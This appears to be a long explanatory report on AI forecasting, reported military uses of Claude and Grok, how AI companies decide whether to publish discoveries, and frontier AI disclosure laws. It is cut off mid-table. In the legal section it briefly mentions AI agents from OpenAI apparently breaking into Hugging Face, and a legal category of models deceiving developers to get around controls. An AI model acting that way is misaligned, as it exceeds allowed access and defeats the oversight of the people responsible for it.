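Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives some of the questions. Competitors had to predict whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost. They also had to predict whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship. The organisers scored each forecast by how far it was from the right answer, so a forecast of 90% scored better than one of 60% if the event happened, and worse if it didn't.

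The best forecasting systems come from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, which build them around language models from larger companies. A system may use several models to research different parts of a question and then have them debate the answer. Its developers can test it on past events after removing any information about what happened. They can then change its instructions and repeat the test, which they couldn't do with a person who remembers the outcome.

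Luck helps decide who comes first among hundreds of entrants, so one win is weak evidence that the winner is the best forecaster. Luck is a less convincing explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five. Preseen's system had also come third in the spring Cup. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on a separate set of questions.

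But the people in the Cup shared only $5,000 in prize money, so the best human forecasters had little reason to spend weeks on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen and so has an interest in the systems' reputation, concedes that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. AI systems are probably now about as good as top human forecasters on questions of this type, but the Cup doesn't establish that they are better.

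AI systems may be worse at questions that matter more to governments, such as how a new policy would affect crime. Answering these requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test.

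Some forecasters have bet on their systems' predictions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. This is weaker evidence than the Cup because journalists write about the biggest winners and rarely about people who used similar tools and lost, and because it is unclear how many of the decisions were Summer's own. FutureSearch has gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

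Preseen's other co-founder says that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy such forecasts. A fund profits from a good forecast only while other traders don't have it, so it has a strong incentive to keep its best results private. Mantic has also worked for the British government, which may have other reasons to keep forecasts private.

### Claude in Venezuela

The US military uses commercial language models inside larger systems, so it is hard to tell what the models themselves contribute. The best known is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other material from more than 150 sources to help officers plan operations. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Claude was among the language models installed on it.

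The first widely reported military case was the raid of 3 January 2026, in which US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the forces used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Neither outlet could establish what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so Claude may have done similar work in the raid, but this is a guess.

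No official seems to have confirmed the reports directly. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic said it couldn't comment on any specific operation, according to Newser's *Anthropic's Bot Reportedly Helped Capture Maduro*. At a later Senate hearing, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic had "questioned the Maduro raid and whether their software was used inappropriately", according to the transcript that Senator Mark Kelly's office included in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*. Michael's complaint makes it more likely that the forces used Claude, but he didn't say that they had.

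### Claude and Grok in the Iran war

The evidence of AI use is better for the war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February. Just before the attack, the government broke with Anthropic, which wanted guarantees that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but gave them six months to do so.

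Officials have confirmed that the military kept using Claude in the war. In March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). At the hearing, Kelly quoted testimony from the Pentagon's chief information officer that this use was "active right now", and Michael didn't dispute it.

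They have said much less about Claude's tasks. In CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, Michael said the department used Claude to synthesise documents and make logistics more efficient, "among other tasks", but he was describing its use in general. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. His spokesman told Manson that AI did the initial screening of incoming data, but declined to name the tools or their makers.

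Two unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance (cited in News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles (quoted in Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). The two accounts are consistent, though the newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people. Claude probably helped to choose targets, but it is unclear whether it found them itself or mostly summarised and sorted what other software had found.

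In June, the government gave some of the credit to Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines at a data centre without permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and submitted a sworn statement in which Stanley said Grok was already in use within Maven.

Maven enabled US forces to strike 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to the statement reported in The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). The Justice Department said in its motion that Grok enabled this, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*.

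The motion's version is doubtful. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the war, so the 96 hours were probably the opening four days. About two weeks later, Stanley was still saying that it would take more than a month to replace Anthropic's products. Grok may have run alongside Claude from the start, since Maven can hold several models. But the government was trying to show that xAI's data centre was vital to national security, so it had a reason to give Grok as much credit as possible. Stanley's sworn statement is good evidence that Grok was part of Maven by June, but it is weak evidence that Grok produced the 2,000 strikes. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing doesn't describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself.

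### Why the military record is so thin

Classification is the most obvious reason. Americans who handle classified information must agree not to reveal it, and the government can prosecute them if they do. The Justice Department described Grok as one of only three models suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. Almost everything a model does on those networks is secret by default, including routine work.

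Defence contracts often forbid a company to release information about its work without the government's approval, even when the work is unclassified. Anthropic's refusal to comment on specific operations is consistent with such a restriction but doesn't prove that one applied.

A developer may not know what its model has done. Anthropic could report the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because it could read the group's conversations with Claude. A senior official told Axios that after the Maduro raid, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the forces had used Claude (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Anthropic denied discussing the matter with Palantir beyond routine technical conversations. Michael told the senators that during the Iran war, the Pentagon stopped Anthropic's updates and froze access to the code.

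Even people with full access might struggle to say which results a model was responsible for. Linux maintainers can trace a patch they accept to the flaw it fixes and to whoever reported it. But a military strike may depend on a satellite, several pieces of software and dozens of officers, and the damage doesn't show which of them made the important contribution.

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to TRT World, a preliminary inquiry found that officers had relied on outdated intelligence that still listed the building as part of a military base. Common Dreams reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target. An AI tool may have repeated the error, failed to notice it, or played no part.

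For these reasons, the absence of public cases from an army or intelligence agency is weak evidence of how much it uses these models. Much of what is known about their use in the Iran war came out through Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the sworn statement about Grok exists because the NAACP sued over gas turbines.

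## How do companies decide what to publish?

A company that discovers something with its own model can usually choose what to do with the discovery, whereas armed forces keep most of their work with AI secret by default. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three discoveries. It published one in mathematics for anyone to study, and another in computer science while outside experts began writing an explanation. It gave the third, in physics, to a small group of theorists and let them decide whether anyone else would see it.

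### Why companies publish

Scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, so a rival's announcement can force a company to decide whether to publish. On 8 September OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had released work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after word of his research spread and of copying the pair's unusual approach, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster also accused the company of pressing him not to credit Alpöge because Alpöge works for a competitor.

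OpenAI writes in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training the model on 28 August, only 11 days before the announcement. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, complained in an open letter that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work.

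A company may also publish to warn people. On 21 September OpenAI said that the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and that its staff had discussed how to inform the community so that the field could prepare. This is a good reason to announce results early. But OpenAI had no papers ready, so it announced more than 100 solved problems without naming them. Because nobody could check the claim, the warning looked much like a boast.

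Companies also publish for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both now have science blogs. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) promises practical workflows for scientists, and OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* promises examples of how researchers use its models, including where a method falls short. Such articles can be useful to science and also teach potential customers how to use the products.

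Publishing probably helps with recruitment too. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that companies release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly to help their brand and recruiting. Discoveries should attract researchers in a similar way. *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that many of his colleagues used to be scientists or mathematicians and still want to make discoveries. A company that never let such people publish would find it harder to hire them.

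### Why they hold back

OpenAI first had to weigh an information hazard in 2019, when it built GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use the model to write phishing emails, so it released a series of versions and watched for abuse. After seeing no significant misuse, it released the full model.

A year later OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the model itself. It said that selling access would pay for its research and let it respond more easily to misuse. The commercial reason and the safety reason led to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. The same is true of many later decisions. In 2026 OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a largely undisclosed group, reportedly about 20 organisations, according to IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow*. OpenAI may have been cautious, but limited access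 can also make a product more attractive.

Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, argued for the opposite policy, in which developers release everything, let everybody find the problems and then fix them. This works well for ordinary bugs but badly for a method of making a pathogen, because nobody can take the information back.

Companies also withhold information to keep it from rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for removing, from the assessment of its research pace, most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

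Unverified results can embarrass a company. Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI’s Latest ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* recounts that Kevin Weil mistakenly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Demis Hassabis of rival Google DeepMind called the mistake embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. OpenAI was more careful with the physics proofs a year later, saying it had postponed their release until it had a version in Lean.

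Some work stays unpublished only because nobody has time to write it up. OpenAI started a separate blog for its safety researchers to share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published" (*Hello World*) because it was too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. Every large research organisation has a lot of material like this.

Legal considerations are harder to document, since companies seldom admit to them. OpenAI faces lawsuits over alleged plagiarism and copyright infringement. A detailed log of how a model reached a result might show which copyrighted works it had learned from, and the plaintiffs could use that as evidence. This gives OpenAI a reason to withhold such logs, but any claim that the lawsuits have influenced a particular decision is only a guess.

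Patents give companies a clearer reason to withhold results. Buntz reports in *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer* that in January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, outlined how licensing and intellectual-property agreements could give the company a share in the value of discoveries. Anthropic has begun running its own drug-discovery programmes. In much of the world, including Europe, inventors lose the right to a patent if they publish before applying for one. Nobody can patent a theorem, so a company loses much less by publishing a proof than by publishing a promising drug molecule. OpenAI's openness about mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would be equally open about chemistry.

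### Unpatched flaws and cryptographic hashes

A company that finds a software flaw can do harm by publishing it too early or too late. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is meant to avoid both: the finder tells the software's maker first and the public later. The finder commonly gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. Without a deadline, the maker could ignore the report while somebody else found the same flaw and exploited it.

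This procedure suits a researcher with a few flaws to report. In April 2026 Anthropic had far more, found by Claude Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *OpenAI #16*, that Anthropic had partnered with leading cybersecurity firms to try to fix thousands of zero-days. While most of the flaws were unpatched, the company published only cryptographic hashes of some of its reports.

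A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file.

A company can use this to commit itself to a report without revealing it. It first adds a long random string *r* to the report *m*, then calculates

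*c* = H(*r* followed by *m*),

where H is the hash function. It publishes *c* somewhere with a reliable date and keeps *r* and *m* secret. After the repair it publishes both, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches *c*, the company must have had the report by that date. The random string prevents outsiders from guessing a short report, hashing their guess and comparing it with *c*.

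To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different reports with the same hash and choose later which one to reveal. With SHA-256, the best known general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

A matching hash doesn't show that the report is correct, that an AI system wrote it, or that nobody else had found the flaw first. A company could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. It can avoid suspicion of doing this by promising to reveal every report, including the mistaken ones, by a fixed date.

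Hashes would be useful in mathematics as well. If OpenAI and Buckmaster had both published hashes of their drafts during the summer, other mathematicians could now check what each of them had and when. This would narrow the argument over whether OpenAI took the idea from Buckmaster, though it wouldn't settle it.

### The three results of 26 October

The mathematical result is about waves. Ripples spread across a pond can meet at one point and form a tall spike, but the spike soon disappears. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured how much smoother a wave must be when averaged over a period of time than at its worst moment. Mathematicians call this effect local smoothing, and OpenAI claims to have proved Sogge's conjecture in every dimension.

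Mathematicians already knew that such a proof would settle other famous questions, including the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. The segments can overlap so much that the set has no volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have the full dimension of the space. The two problems are related because waves can travel along thin tubes, and how much the waves pile up depends on how much tubes pointing in different directions can overlap.

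The computer science result is about 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. The puzzle has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods are faster, but the worst-case time for all the known ones still grew exponentially with *n*.

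The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that no method can do fundamentally better. More exactly, there is some number δ greater than zero for which no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in about 2^(δ*n*) steps. OpenAI claims to have found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that for any δ, however small. As an illustration, with 400 variables 2ⁿ is a number with 121 digits, while 2 to the power of √*n* is only about a million. (OpenAI's algorithm isn't necessarily that fast.)

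This would be a major result because hundreds of papers assume ETH, typically to show that some other problem has no fast solution. If ETH is false, faster algorithms for those problems may exist, but they would still have to be found. OpenAI's algorithm is slower than P = NP would require, so it doesn't solve the more famous P versus NP problem. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version confirms a slightly weaker time limit than the paper claims, but that this is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

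The physics result concerns quantum field theories, which treat particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. Physicists use one kind, Yang–Mills theories, to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. They make excellent predictions with these theories, but nobody had proved that a realistic one exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Solving the Clay Institute's Yang–Mills prize problem requires this proof and a proof of the mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

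OpenAI claims to have existence proofs for Yang–Mills theory, the theory of the strong force and what it calls a "unified completion" of the Standard Model. It doesn't claim to have proved the mass gap. The existence proofs are separate from the lattice definition of the Standard Model it announced in November.

### The three release strategies

OpenAI had learned from the reaction to its 722 manuscripts three weeks earlier. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* now describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new results, and says these experts recommended the three release strategies.

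OpenAI published the manuscript on local smoothing so that mathematicians could work through it however they liked. It also published the AI's output on the exponential time hypothesis, but a group is writing its own explanation. The group includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who has disproved some versions of it. They are close to ideal reviewers because they know the subject as well as anyone, and the first two would have to accept that their own conjecture was wrong.

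OpenAI left the release of the physics proofs to the physics group, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, leads the group. The other members are Arthur Jaffe, a co-founder of the Clay Institute, and the theorists Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

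The terms for all the groups are generous. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that the scientists are unpaid volunteers who don't have to sign confidentiality agreements, so they can discuss the work, share the material and publish their own conclusions. OpenAI won't seek academic credit for the discoveries, and the groups will identify the earlier research the models drew on. The company also gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and conferences about AI-produced results.

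OpenAI hasn't imposed secrecy on the physicists, so they have apparently chosen to keep the proofs private. They may want to understand the proofs before others write papers about them, and they would also benefit from a head start. The group has given an email address for questions, but the proofs don't seem to have appeared since.

### The critics of the release

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected on his blog within days. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, he wrote that he couldn't tell from the announcement what OpenAI had proved. A theory in a finite box, for example, would be much easier to construct than one in infinite space. He also couldn't tell which "unified" theory OpenAI meant.

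One of Woit's readers also pointed out that somebody could construct a theory that satisfies all the usual axioms and later discover that its particles never interact, which would make it useless as a description of the nuclear forces. Physicists seem to have no standard list of tests for recognising the real Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI said it had finished the Lean version of its Yang–Mills proof on 16 October, but Lean can't settle whether the proof is about the real theory, just as it couldn't for the lattice result.

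Woit also objected to unequal access. A workshop on AI and particle theory had taken place in California the week before the announcement, and he supposed that some participants already knew what OpenAI had but couldn't discuss it publicly. He thought Gross's group should disband, and noted that Jaffe is its only expert in rigorous constructions of this kind. Because most of the people best qualified to check the proofs are outside the group, the secrecy is harder to defend as a way of checking them.

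Woit reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details. Its nine members include Edward Witten, who, with Jaffe, wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem. Jaffe belongs to a group that took the opposite position on whether other people should see the solution.

OpenAI can't easily dismiss this criticism as hostile, because it helped create AGMAI. The company approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members receive no money from OpenAI and, apart from what he called the obvious confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

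The group had published its general advice a month earlier, after a survey that drew more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. It asks companies that do so anyway to release significant results as soon as possible, explain how they chose the problems, and state how many comparable problems the models failed to solve. It also asks them to pay for the work of understanding the results but let the mathematical community direct it.

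OpenAI followed some of this advice on 26 October by providing money and leaving the explanations to outsiders. But it didn't follow the advice on prompt release in physics, and it was clearly still testing problems on its internal models. The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports AGMAI's concern that such testing could create a two-tier system, in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else.

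Other mathematicians think OpenAI publishes too much. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the October release of 722 manuscripts a demonstration of power. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) first objects that mathematicians had never asked for the work.

OpenAI is criticized both for publishing hundreds of papers and for keeping a few proofs back. Both complaints arise because only OpenAI can use the model that produced the results. If physicists could run the model themselves, they would depend much less on five people's decision to share its output.

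OpenAI has replied in part by asking for suggestions on how to broaden participation in the process. A commenter on Woit's blog defended the company by saying that the physicists, not OpenAI, had decided to keep the proofs private. That seems to be true, but OpenAI let them decide and could have published the proofs itself. AGMAI's own rule is that a company remains responsible for its decisions even when it has taken advice.

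OpenAI also argues, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, that a handful of companies and rich laboratories shouldn't keep the gains from frontier AI to themselves. The company promised free access to 100,000 researchers and has since doubled the number. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* reports that OpenAI plans to spend more than $250 million on outside research, including this programme, through 2027. The programme helps scientists who couldn't otherwise afford the best public models. But it doesn't include the unreleased model behind the disputed results, so it doesn't answer AGMAI's main objection.

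### Altman's answer

By the end of October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confirmed that the company held more unpublished breakthroughs. Asked on the Cheeky Pint podcast whether it did, he replied, "We do. Of course", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. He also argued that humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and that OpenAI should not be "sitting on" a major scientific discovery.

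These two statements are compatible if OpenAI is only taking time to check its results. OpenAI says its models produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, almost seven weeks before the announcement. A company that makes one notable discovery a week and takes six weeks to check and write up each one will always have about six unpublished discoveries, even if it intends to publish all of them.

The statements are harder to reconcile if some results have been ready for months. Altman's principle also covers only "fundamental" discoveries, so OpenAI could follow it and still withhold a profitable drug, a better way to train models or a new kind of cyberattack. The company would have stronger reasons to withhold any of these than to withhold a theorem.

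Altman's four-word answer is an acknowledgement without evidence. It doesn't show how many results OpenAI has, what they are about or whether they are correct. He had little to lose by giving it, since people who expect more breakthroughs will keep paying attention to the company. But the answer is quite believable, because OpenAI had just announced proofs it had held for weeks.

### Are the disclosures marketing?

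AGMAI advised companies not to use mathematical results as "marketing vehicles", which suggests that many mathematicians suspect they do. Marketing would help explain why OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution hours after a rival's, and why it published the Linux results one day before unveiling GPT-6 Cyber. It would also help explain why companies pick famous problems and say little about failures. Investors may be the most important audience. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist linked the false Erdős claim to the high valuations of AI companies, including OpenAI, then worth $500 billion.

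Other decisions are harder to explain as marketing. OpenAI waited more than five weeks for the Lean version of its Yang–Mills proof, then kept what may be its most impressive result out of public view. It also gave up academic credit, and in its Linux report it admitted that 20 exploits had used the wrong flaw. Calling these decisions marketing too, because modesty and mystery can impress people, would make any decision count as marketing. The theory would then no longer help predict what a company will publish.

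A commercial motive also does not show that a claim is false. The Bloomberg columnist was right that OpenAI had exaggerated, but she also argued that language models were still "glorified pattern-matching tools" and that real progress in reasoning would probably need other methods. A year later, human experts had worked through a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by one of OpenAI's models. Marketing probably affects which results a company announces and when, but the only way to find out whether they are true is to check the evidence.

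The Economist accepts that AI companies want prestige and profit from doing science themselves instead of only selling tools to scientists, but argues that their main reason is probably to improve their models. Companies train models partly by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding them for success. As the models get better, the companies run out of problems that are hard enough. Unsolved mathematical problems are extremely hard, and a program such as Lean can still check the answers.

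Some people have speculated that OpenAI's October papers were the by-product of such training. If so, AGMAI is in effect asking companies to give up some of their best training material when it tells them to stop testing advanced problems on private models. It is less certain whether this training also helps with other tasks, but The Economist cites preliminary work led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which a version of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on protein-folding questions also became better at other kinds of reasoning.

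This account also helps explain why a company might leave a result unpublished for a long time. If the main purpose of solving a problem was to improve the model, the company gets most of the benefit before anyone decides whether to write a paper.

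## What are companies obliged to disclose?

The main laws on frontier AI are about risk, and none of them requires a company to announce what its models have achieved. OpenAI could have withheld its Yang–Mills proof, and Anthropic its viral enzymes, without breaking these laws. The laws also don't require a company to disclose a profitable drug or a better way to train models.

A dangerous discovery is a harder case. Suppose a biologist at an AI company gives an unreleased model some data on a common virus, and the model works out how to make the virus far more lethal. Only the company's staff can use the model, and nobody has been harmed yet. Whether the company has to tell anyone depends on the details of four laws.

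### The four laws

California's SB 53 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. A late amendment brought it closer to California's law, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

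All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market. It adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses one. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply.

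Each state requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model. This report summarises the risk assessments and the role of outside testers, and it can be part of a system card. The other main duties are as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
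|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | No equivalent |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
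| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The figures for the Illinois fines come from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Illinois developers must register with the state from January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

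The states all let a company redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They also all require the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. In the EU, companies send detailed reports on their models to the AI Office, and the code asks them to publish summaries only where these help manage the risks.

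### Who would hear about the virus?

The state laws would not require the company in the example to publish anything. The transparency report is due when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment.

The deadlines for incidents wouldn't apply either, because a discovery that has hurt nobody is not a "critical safety incident". The states recognise four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with the model and the other after the developer loses control of it. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. All three states also have a 24-hour deadline when life is in imminent danger, but it covers only these incidents.

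By this definition, even the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI. The break-in apparently killed nobody, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The confidential summaries are more likely to reveal the discovery. A large developer must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of those risks. If the company reassessed its model after the discovery, the office would receive the summary within about three months, unless the company had set a different reasonable schedule.

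That summary might not mention the virus. It has to cover the company's assessment, so it could report a higher biological risk without explaining why. The public would not see the summary, because the law exempts such documents from public records requests.

If the company made no new assessment, it would have nothing to summarise. It might then be breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI spent on computing for its October search of the Linux kernel.

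All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knew about the virus result could stay silent, but it could not deny the result or tell the public that its models were no help with biological weapons.

A dangerous discovery in computer security would be even less likely to reach a regulator. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but, on a plain reading, not a large stock of exploits that the company's staff could use themselves.

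New York and Illinois would treat the virus in much the same way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. New York's new office can consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to require reports of dangerous discoveries without a new law.

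EU law is less clear. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use". Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Some purely internal uses are exempt under the same recital, but models with systemic risk should always be covered.

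A company could still argue that a model its staff use only in San Francisco is not in service in the EU. Even if the Act applied, the company would have to report an incident only if it involved actual harm or a serious security breach. The code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for systems used only internally, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

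No law clearly requires the company to tell anyone in the first days after the discovery, though a few officials in California might learn of an increased risk within three months.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a federal bill that Congress had not passed, and found three general weaknesses that lead to results like this one.

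The laws are often vague about which internal uses they cover. California and New York require a company to explain how it reviews the risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", but they don't define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. If one biologist used a model for an afternoon, that would probably not be extensive by any of these measures.

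Another weakness is that the rules are written for models that change in distinct steps. A released product has versions, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and keep giving it new tools. Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The EU code requires a fresh assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer decides what is material.

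Regulators also don't know which internal models exist. When a company sells a model, users and independent researchers soon find out what it can do, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask. New York's register will list the large developers but not the models they are running.

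Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, and the audits it requires partly address this last problem. The auditor must have access to whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted documents. The company pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

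These audits have limits too. The company can forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits are meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass. An auditor would also come only once a year, perhaps many months after the virus result.

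### What companies could report about internal models

The laws require reports about internal use but let companies decide much of what those reports contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions in four categories. It also considers how each kind of disclosure could do harm and how to reduce the risk.

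| Category | What the company would report | Main risks | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
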